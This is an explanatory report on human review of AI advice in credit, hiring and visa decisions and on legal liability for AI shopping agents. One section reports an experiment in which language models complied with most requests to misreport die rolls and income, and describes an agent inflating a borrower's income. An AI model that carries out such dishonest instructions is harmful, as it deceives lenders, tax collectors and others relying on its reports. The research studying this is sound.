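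The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. In the lending version, an applicant who received 100 points could turn them into 300 and then pay back any amount, including nothing. Bankers could earn what their chosen borrower had decided to repay, converted at €4.30 per 100 points. In the hiring version, employers earned more if their chosen applicant had solved more sums in five minutes.

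Participants saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third decided without AI. Another third saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and the screen showed which characteristics had counted for or against each applicant.

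Even when the AI strongly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They didn't rate the fair AI as fairer than the discriminatory one, and they were no more likely to follow it.

In describing this result, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of AI. Both descriptions fit the data, but the second could suggest that people usually followed the advice.

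Ignoring the advice was expensive. The table shows the average repayment on a 100-point loan.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Borrowers the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

If bankers with the discriminatory AI had followed it every time, they would have roughly doubled their gain over the 100 points lent. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers had only 528 applicants and didn't set any aside for a final test. But the bankers did no better with AI than without it, and hardly better than if they had picked borrowers at random.

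Although participants rejected a lot of advice, they didn't filter out the bias. They were less likely to choose Italian applicants when they had the discriminatory AI than when they had no AI. Without AI, participants favoured women on average. Both AIs reduced this preference, the discriminatory one by grading men higher and the fair one by leaving gender out. Among male participants, however, the discriminatory AI produced a bias against women. The report's summary states that this AI introduced such a bias without limiting the claim to male participants, although the detailed results show less gender discrimination overall.

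The fair AI didn't prevent discrimination either, since German participants who used it were still biased against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether accurate advice might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Suppose an employer will hire a man unless a woman is at least two points better, and the woman is one point better. With an accurate AI, the employer sees the one-point gap and hires the man. Without it, the employer might overestimate the gap at three points and hire the woman. Accurate advice didn't seem to have this effect in the experiment, where people's stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

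A bank that measured independence by how often staff overrode the software would have rated these participants as very independent. Asking them whether they had relied on the AI wouldn't have helped much, because those who said they had were no more likely to have followed it. The bank could learn more by planting files with known errors and recording how many its reviewers catch, along with how many error-free files they overturn.

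Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 participants. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its practices, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases, though the bankers' results in the experiment don't support this. One interviewee asked whose perspective the AI was supposed to take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." If reviewers see their job that way, an approval step may protect the bank from bad loans but not protect borrowers from discrimination.

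The experiment differs from ordinary lending in ways that could have encouraged people to reject advice. Participants did the unfamiliar work of predicting how much a stranger would return in a game, and they didn't have to justify overrides to a manager or clear a queue. In a real bank, the pressure to do both could make people accept far more of the software's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

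### When reviewers improved the result

Human review improved decisions in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment with loan evaluators. Tian Lu of Arizona State University, who worked on the study, described it in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, so evaluators usually did best to follow it. The gains came from the few cases in which they corrected its mistakes.

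The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Evaluators who saw them didn't disagree with the recommendations much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to be right. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose reasons seemed inconsistent. For example, if software recommended rejecting a baker's application and listed her steady income as a warning sign, an evaluator could spot the mistake. An evaluator who saw only the recommendation would have to find the problem unaided.

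The evaluators reduced the number of good borrowers refused without significantly increasing the number of loans that defaulted. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Lu does not say in the interview how large these effects were, so the result shows that selective review can work but not how much a lender should expect to gain.

Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw which characteristics had influenced the AI, but this didn't help them. The results may differ because loan evaluators know what a sensible reason for refusing a loan looks like, whereas nobody has much experience of predicting behaviour in a repayment game. Lu's result also fits the earlier experiment in which credit officers improved on a model's assessment when they could adjust it with a slider.

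### The order in which people see things

An earlier experiment compared several ways of presenting the same advice. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, published in 2019, asked 732 Americans recruited online to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant assessed 40 real loans from the company Lending Club, whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Participants were randomly assigned to one of six versions:

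| Version | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The borrower's details, without advice |
| Prediction | The details and the software's estimate |
| Default | The same, with the software's estimate already filled in as the answer |
| Update | The details alone, then the software's estimate and a chance to revise their own |
| Explanation | The details, the software's estimate and the main factors that raised or lowered it |
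| Feedback | The details and the software's estimate, then whether the borrower had defaulted |

Green and Chen scored each estimate with this formula, where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a loan that was repaid:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

A participant who estimated a 30% risk of default would score 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if the borrower defaulted. Participants earned more for higher scores, so they had a reason to give their honest estimate.

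Every version with advice except Feedback reliably improved on the baseline, and Update, in which people gave a provisional answer before seeing the software's estimate, worked best. People who have already studied a file may notice when the estimate doesn't fit it, while people who see the estimate first may look for reasons to agree. A lender could easily adopt this order by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a provisional answer. The software would then save less time, because the reviewer would have to read the whole file.

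The improvement didn't mean that people had learned when to trust the software. To measure its influence, Green and Chen used:

influence = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (software's estimate − own estimate)

If a participant first estimates a 20% risk, learns that the software's estimate is 40% and settles on 30%, the software's influence is 0.5. A good reviewer would let the software have more influence when it was accurate and less when it was wrong. Participants did not do this in any of the versions. They became more accurate because the advice was usually better than their own guesses, so their results are weak evidence of how they would handle a bad recommendation.

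Feedback may have had little effect because the outcome of a single loan is weak evidence of whether the risk estimate was accurate. About a quarter of the borrowers defaulted. If one of them had been correctly rated at a 10% risk, a participant might wrongly conclude that the estimate had been too low. Feedback about facts should be more useful, since an underwriter who learns that a bonus was annual and not monthly knows what to check next time.

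### Time, written reasons and freedom to disagree

None of these experiments varied how long people had for each file, so the fall from 40% to 25% in the illustration is an assumption. Participants made only 12 or 40 decisions each, too few to show how months of approving nearly everything affect someone's attention. A lender or visa office could test both effects by planting errors and randomly giving some reviewers more time.

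Asking reviewers to write down their reasons could help or hurt, depending on which decisions they must explain. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a way to justify their overrides, and one banker they interviewed described being able to depart from a recommendation with a good justification. Written justifications help a bank spot prejudice. But if reviewers have to write a paragraph to disagree and only click to agree, busy ones have an incentive to agree. The bank could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where reviewers agree.

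Letting reviewers disagree with an AI isn't enough by itself to improve their decisions. The participants in Italy and Germany were told they could ignore the AI and often did, but they didn't choose better borrowers. Green and Chen cite similar evidence from American courts, where judges frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial. Lu recommends setting rules for when staff may override the software, then checking how their overrides affect both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. This seems sensible, provided the rules leave room for unusual cases that nobody foresaw. Penalising every override that turns out badly would probably teach staff to agree with the software.

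### When advice changes the reviewer's priorities

A reviewer can make more accurate predictions and still make decisions that the institution didn't intend. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment with 2,140 people recruited online, some of whom decided whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Such a programme is meant to help people with low incomes as well as to avoid defaults.

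The researchers separated each decision into two parts: how risky a participant thought the applicant was, and whether the participant would lend at that level of risk. People who saw the software's estimates were less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk. For example, if two participants both believed that an applicant had a 20% chance of defaulting, the one who had seen the software's estimate was less likely to approve the loan. The software therefore did more than improve participants' predictions. It also changed their attitude to risk, and this change reduced the amount of aid by 8.3%.

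A programme that would otherwise have lent $10 million would therefore lend about $9.2 million, although nobody decided to make it stricter. Checking the software for errors wouldn't reveal the problem, because its estimates could all be accurate. The finding somewhat supports Canada's policy of not showing visa officers the sorting system's analysis, since a risk warning could make an officer more cautious about an applicant's other circumstances too.

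The participants were laypeople in a simulation, and experienced loan officers might react less strongly. But Green and Chen cite research in which financial professionals showed some of the same biases as laypeople, sometimes more strongly, so experience may not protect loan officers.

### Letting a machine cheat

The experiments above examined the danger that a person would fail to correct a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who instructed a machine and could profit from its false reports. They used a well-known test of honesty in which participants privately see a die roll and report it, earning as many cents as the number they report. Over ten rolls, honest reporting earns about 35 cents on average, and always reporting a 6 earns 60.

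In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who delegated gave instructions in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Others chose a set of honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest example reports for the machine to learn from. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The table shows roughly how many people were honest.

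| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for a machine | 75% |
| By choosing examples for a machine | 50% |
| By setting a machine's goal | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. That is hard to avoid for someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6", but someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the method to the machine and may not think of it as lying. The results were almost the same in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever way they had to give instructions.

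The researchers next tested instructions written in ordinary language, which is how most people would instruct a shopping or mortgage agent. Participants judged that about a quarter of their own instructions asked for some cheating, while independent readers put the figure at 40%. People didn't clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human agent, so the way they give instructions may matter more than who or what receives them.

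But human and machine agents responded very differently. The researchers paid 975 people to act as agents, with a financial reason to follow their instructions, and also sent the instructions to four language models. When asked to cheat on every roll, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98% of the time. People were much more likely to refuse and report the rolls honestly, even though this cost them money.

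A second task was closer to filling in a form. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a tax. Those instructing a human agent wanted 85.0% of their income declared on average, only slightly more than the 82.9% for those instructing a machine. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, while human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across the two tasks.

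Köbis and colleagues tried to stop the models from cheating by adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity usually helped less than a direct ban on misreporting the die roll or the income, and the ban worked best at the end of the user's message. This is a problem for companies that sell general-purpose agents, because they would have to anticipate each kind of dishonesty and ban it separately. Developers can't assume that a newer model will be more honest, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four tested, was the easiest to dissuade. However, all four models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

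### Why approval doesn't restore restraint

Suppose a borrower tells an agent to get her the largest mortgage it can, and the agent reports her annual bonus as monthly income. Showing her the completed form could fix the error if she doesn't know about it, but asking for her approval won't help if she has noticed it and let it stand. A human broker might have refused to submit the form, although some would have gone along with it, as many of the human agents in the experiment did. Software that nearly always complies leaves little chance of a refusal. The lender then has to catch the false income itself, for example by comparing it with her bank deposits.

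The same could happen when a visa applicant asks an agent for the most convincing letter possible, or a seller tells one to maximise sales. Köbis and colleagues give the example of ride-sharing software designed to maximise profit that urged drivers to move in order to create artificial price surges. An institution can therefore weaken its own restraint by giving an agent a target without asking how the agent meets it.

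The experiments involved a few cents and no risk of prosecution, so they don't show how many people would let an agent lie on a mortgage or visa application, where both the reward and the punishment are much larger. They do suggest a form design in which the agent, before submitting, shows the borrower the income it plans to report alongside the figure on her payslip and asks her to enter the correct amount. She could still lie, but she would have to enter the false amount herself, much like the participants who reported their own die rolls, 95% of whom were honest.

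## Law and contracts: who answers for the agent and who can demand a human

A borrower who types a false income into a form is clearly responsible for it, but responsibility is less obvious when her agent fills in the form or buys the wrong television. American law mostly treats an authorised purchase as the user's own, so the user usually pays for an agent's mistake unless the store accepts a return or a payment company has promised to cover it. People dealing with an institution's software have clearer rights, especially in Europe, but many of those rights cover only the final decision and not the sorting that comes before it.

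### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log into a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity then declined to add labels that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's visits.

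On 9 March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon's refusal mattered even if shoppers had given the assistant permission to use their accounts. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had similarly ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The order against Perplexity never took effect because stays suspended it during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026).

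On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works:

1. The shopper asks the assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the shopper's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out what to do next and send instructions back.
4. The shopper's browser carries out the instructions and sends the request to Amazon.

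Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" enters a computer system without permission, and the judges took that word to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an AI browser. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

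Amazon had argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address automatically. The comparison is a bit generous to Perplexity, because someone who uses autofill knows which address will appear, while someone who asks for a good television doesn't know which one the assistant will pick. The court looked at which computer sent the request, which is easy to establish but has little to do with who chose the television.

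The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws, and they left open claims based on contracts or negligence. The result could be different for an agent that has more independence or that contacts a store directly from its developer's servers. Many shopping agents run on their developers' servers. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September. The case has gone back to the district court.

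The ruling also does not require Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still block them by technical means, as it did with Meta's Muse, and a footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's right to restrict them through its terms of service.

### Freedom to choose an agent, and the bill for its mistakes

Judge Milan Smith wrote that keeping the assistant off Amazon "would impair consumer choice". The decision protects that choice by treating the assistant's visit as the shopper's own, so a shopper can use an agent that the store would rather exclude. If courts applied the same reasoning to orders, whatever the assistant ordered would also count as the shopper's purchase.

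The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other kinds of case. A shopper might therefore still recover money from the company after a bad purchase, though no appeals court has yet said in what circumstances.

Shoppers could also face claims from the store. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could sue Perplexity's users for hacking or on other grounds. A store has little to gain from suing a customer over a small purchase, and would more likely close the account. Goldman is more concerned that other websites will add rules against agents to their terms, and that people will unknowingly break them. He also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that websites need legal help against hostile visitors.

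Amazon told the court that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for its customers. The judges found this evidence weak and abstract. The tests in mock shops support the concern more strongly, but the shopper, not Amazon, bears the loss from a poor choice. The concern is therefore a better argument for holding the agent's maker responsible than for letting a store block the agent.

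### A mistaken $400 purchase

Suppose a shopper in Ohio authorises an agent to buy a 50-inch television from Best Buy for under $450 without asking her again. The agent orders a 43-inch one for $400. Best Buy delivers what the agent ordered, and nobody has stolen anything.

| Rule or promise | Who pays the $400 | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Store's returns policy | Best Buy, if the return qualifies | Little |
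| Electronic-contract law | Shopper | Whether she can cancel because of her own agent's error |
| Debit-card rules | Probably the shopper | Whether software counts as a person she authorised |
| Credit-card rules | Shopper, or usually the store if she wins a dispute | Whether a correctly filled but mistaken order qualifies |
| Best Buy's terms | Shopper | How far a court would enforce them |
| American Express protection | American Express, once the protection starts | Which requests are too vague to cover |
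| Stripe protection | Stripe, if the purchase qualifies | Whether this purchase qualifies |
| Claim against the agent's maker | The maker, if the shopper wins | Almost everything |

A return is the easiest remedy because the shopper doesn't have to prove who was at fault, but it doesn't work for services or non-refundable flights. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells the case of Sebastian Heyneman, a company founder who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford.

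#### Whether the shopper made a contract

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, as worded in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. A shopper therefore can't cancel her agent's order just because she never saw it.

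Section 10 of the act lets an individual cancel a transaction after an error if she had no chance to prevent or correct it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* both treat this as a possible way to undo an agent's mistaken purchase. Captain Compliance's *Your AI Just Bought Something. Now What?* adds that a company can't remove this right through its terms of service.

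The provision doesn't clearly cover the television purchase, though, because the shopper's own agent made the error. The uniform text covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 11 televisions instead of one on a store's website. A judge might still extend the rule to the shopper.

Even on the generous reading, she could lose the right to cancel if she had approved the order on a screen. If the agent had shown her the order before placing it, as Shopify requires of agents that use its browser tools, she would have had a chance to notice the size. But when a buyer approves an order without checking it, the store has a better defence if the buyer later tries to cancel.

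#### What the card rules cover

American law limits what customers lose when someone uses their card without permission. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual caps as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the customer tells the bank in time. The card networks voluntarily charge customers nothing for unauthorised payments. If a thief had hijacked the agent and bought the television, the shopper would probably get all her money back.

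The shopper has much less protection from her own agent. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, generally treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave her card details to whoever made it. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* applies this to software and concludes that the payment counts as authorised even when the agent ignores its instructions. She can prevent later payments by telling the bank she has withdrawn permission, but that doesn't undo the first one.

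The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) also concludes that customers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The association represents banks, which benefit from this reading because they would otherwise bear some of the losses. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) describes a risk that agents will dramatically increase what banks owe.

Regulation E was written for people who lend a card to other people. It doesn't specify whether software counts as a person with authority to move money, according to Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells help with payment disputes. If a court applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and treated the agent as a tool, the payment would count as the shopper's own and the bank would owe her nothing. If the court decided that an agent acting against her instructions was neither the shopper nor someone she had authorised, the bank might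 have to refund her. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no guidance on agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator that could settle the question.

Credit cards give the shopper somewhat better odds. Under Regulation Z, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, a broad test that probably covers her agent. But she can still dispute goods that she didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed. The store can respond by showing that it delivered the 43-inch set it agreed to sell. If she wins anyway, the store usually takes the loss, not the bank.

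An agent could also pay without using a card at all. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may pay through newer systems, including ones based on cryptocurrency, that have lower fees but may lack the protections cards offer. The shopper might save $8 on the television and unknowingly lose her right to dispute the purchase.

For wire transfers and commercial payment orders, a bank and its business customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company therefore has good reason to set tight limits on its purchasing agent before the agent can pay the wrong supplier.

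In Britain, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes credit-card companies share responsibility for many purchases that go wrong. According to Which?'s *I’m a consumer rights expert*, it is unknown whether that protection, or the card networks' own refund process, covers purchases made inside an AI platform.

#### What stores make the customer accept

Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, NDTV Profit reports. Rules added on 26 September 2026 also require customers to ensure that their agents identify themselves, follow Best Buy's guidelines and don't imitate human behaviour or get round security checks, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Few shoppers could tell whether their agent complies. Best Buy can also block any agent at its discretion.

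Target changed its terms in March 2026 before introducing an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini. Under the new terms, purchases by an agent that the customer has authorised are "considered transactions authorized by you" (Thubron, *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*). Customers must also review what the agent does and report problems promptly (Wilkins, *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake*). Target still accepts returns under its normal policy, so the terms matter most for purchases that can't be returned.

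A store can use terms like these to defend itself against its customer, but they don't change the bank's duties after a theft. Even a bank's own contract can't make customers pay more for unauthorised transfers than Regulation E allows, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

#### Promises to pay for an agent's error

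American Express has made the clearest promise to cover agents' mistakes. It announced the promise in April 2026 and, on 13 October, published a system for recording what the customer wanted. The customer approves instructions, such as the store and the maximum price, and the agent receives a payment credential tied to them. The system resembles Google's signed mandates, but American Express also agrees to bear the loss.

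An American Express executive gave the example of an agent that picks Adidas when the customer asked for white Nike trainers in size 9. Inc. Russia reports that the company could stop such a payment before it goes through. It could presumably also stop the payment for the television if the customer's instructions included the screen size. *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit* (Mușat, 2026) reports that, if the payment did go through, American Express says it would protect the customer and also protect the store from a forced refund. American Express would then bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the agent's developer.

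The protection has large gaps. It covers only registered agents that send the customer's approved instructions, and the customer must first try to return the product. It may also exclude subjective requests, such as one for the "best" television, for which people most need an agent's judgement. Customers could not yet rely on the protection in October 2026, because the company's description begins with "in the future" and the system had no live connections to agents that month, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

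Stripe covers certain purchases made through its Link wallet, so the shopper would have to check whether hers was among them.

#### Suing the company that made the agent

The user would most naturally bring a claim against the agent's developer, since its product bought the wrong size. But according to Mondaq, disputes between users and agent companies are the least settled part of the law. Visa requires companies that provide payment agents to register, verify the user's instructions and keep records. A company that follows those rules can avoid penalties from Visa but still face a claim that its agent exceeded the user's instructions.

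Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that who bears the loss will often depend on who can prove what the customer authorised. If the agent recorded only "television, under $450" and the shopper approved that summary, the developer could show that the agent kept to its limits. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a $3,000 holiday for which the agent accepts a non-refundable fare and adds insurance without asking again. The protocol records the terms the agent accepted and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

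For $400, few people would hire a lawyer. Shoppers are likely to depend on returns and payment companies' promises, however the courts eventually rule.

### Which rights reach the sorting step

The law gives some borrowers and visa applicants a right to be told the reasons for a decision or to have a person involved in it. The table shows whether these rights also apply when software only sorts the applicant's file and someone else makes the final decision.

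| Rule | Does it reach sorting? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR, Article 22) | Only if the final decision depends strongly on the software's output | A person's intervention and a chance to object |
| EU consumer-credit directive | Yes, if the sorting is part of assessing whether the borrower can repay | An explanation and a review by the lender |
| American adverse-action notice | Only indirectly, through the reasons for a refusal | Reasons, but no human review |
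| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Yes for the department's duties, but the applicant can challenge only the decision | An explanation of a refusal |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Only if the sorting amounts to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person's intervention and a chance to object |
| EU AI Act | Yes for oversight duties if the software profiles people; the right to an explanation needs a decision | Oversight by trained staff, and an explanation |

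### Credit decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Lenders can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the borrower's explicit consent. If they rely on the contract or on consent, they must let the borrower obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

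The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a lender can have an employee confirm each refusal. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling narrowed that loophole in 2023 by treating a credit score as a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply when a bank's own software sorts applications. Suppose the software marks 300 applications as doubtful. If staff refuse 290 of them, a borrower has a good argument that the software made the decisions, whereas staff who refuse only 120 are plainly weighing other things. The court gave no percentage, so a bank that refuses 220 can't be sure whether those refusals count as automated decisions.

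In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it could be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with a longer record at her current address. If the scoring company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

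Directive (EU) 2023/2225, on consumer credit, avoids the problem with "solely". Its protections apply whenever an assessment of a borrower's ability to repay involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must also tell her about the automated processing and her right to a human assessment.

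The directive's rules are due to apply from 20 November 2026, but they take effect through national law, so a borrower's position depends on whether and how her country has put them into effect. The directive mostly covers loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. The self-employed baker who applies to ING for a mortgage would have to rely on the GDPR and an older mortgage directive. The mortgage directive requires the lender to tell her if it based a refusal on automated processing, but gives her no comparable right to a review.

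The right also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An employee could reread the software's summary, confirm the refusal and claim to have reviewed it. The experiments on human reviewers give little reason to expect such a review to help much.

### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

An American lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, the lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the real ones and more specific than "your score was too low", for example "too little time in your current job".

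The duty is the same whether a person, a scoring model or a language-model agent made the decision, but it may be hardest to meet with an agent. A scoring model's developers can work out which facts lowered a score, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. A lender that copied that reason into a notice could break the rule without knowing it.

A notice also doesn't help an applicant whom the software sent to a slower queue but the lender later approved. A refused applicant can correct a mistake in her credit report and apply again, but she has no right to have a person reconsider her file.

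In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B that would stop applicants from using it to challenge a neutral-looking practice because of its unequal effects on different groups. The proposal left the duty to give reasons in place. But an applicant can't tell from an accurate reason whether the same rule refuses Black applicants more often, so individual notices are a poor replacement for the challenges the proposal would remove.

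### Visa decisions in Canada, Britain and the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make decisions about people or assessments related to those decisions. It therefore applies to triage, and it required the immigration department to publish an impact assessment for its visitor-visa software. But the directive's requirements depend on the system's impact level, which the department determines by answering a questionnaire itself.

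The directive requires a person to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4, but allows software to decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2. The visitor-visa system is at level 2, so the directive alone wouldn't stop the department from letting software refuse applicants. The promise that only officers refuse visas must have another basis, such as the department's own policy, which a later government could change more easily than a statute.

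At level 2, the department must also give a meaningful explanation with a refusal and tell applicants how to challenge it. Both duties apply only to refusals, so they don't help an applicant who is approved after a long wait. The directive is a policy for government departments, not an act of Parliament, so proving that a department broke it may not be enough to win a case.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of Article 22, which had prohibited significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless an exception applied. The Act allows most such decisions, with tighter limits where they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The person affected must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

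These safeguards apply only when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. A visa officer who reads the bank statements and disagrees with some of the software's ratings is clearly involved, but one who sees a red rating and confirms a refusal in 30 seconds may not be. The act requires anyone judging this to consider how far profiling produced the decision, which gives an applicant an argument against a rating like those in the Home Office's old streaming tool. The act also lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could define the test to suit its own visa system.

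The EU AI Act instead regulates the software and the staff who use it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or help authorities examine visa, asylum and residence applications are classified as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The institutions that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each file or a share of planted errors that overseers must catch.

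Lawmakers have postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. Applicants can't rely on them until then, though lenders and consulates can use the time to prepare.

A system used for triage may be exempt from the act's high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment that somebody else makes. The exemption doesn't apply to software that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. A program that copies the dates from a hotel booking could therefore be exempt, while one that rates how likely a visitor is to overstay could not. An agent that summarises a file is harder to classify. It is probably doing clerical work if it lists the documents, but it has begun to evaluate the applicant if it adds that her savings look too low for the trip.

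A person who receives a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the lender or authority to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also applies when the decision wasn't fully automated, such as when an officer relied on a rating. Visa applicants have a harder time finding out that a rating was used, because authorities must register high-risk migration systems in a section of an EU database that the public can't see.
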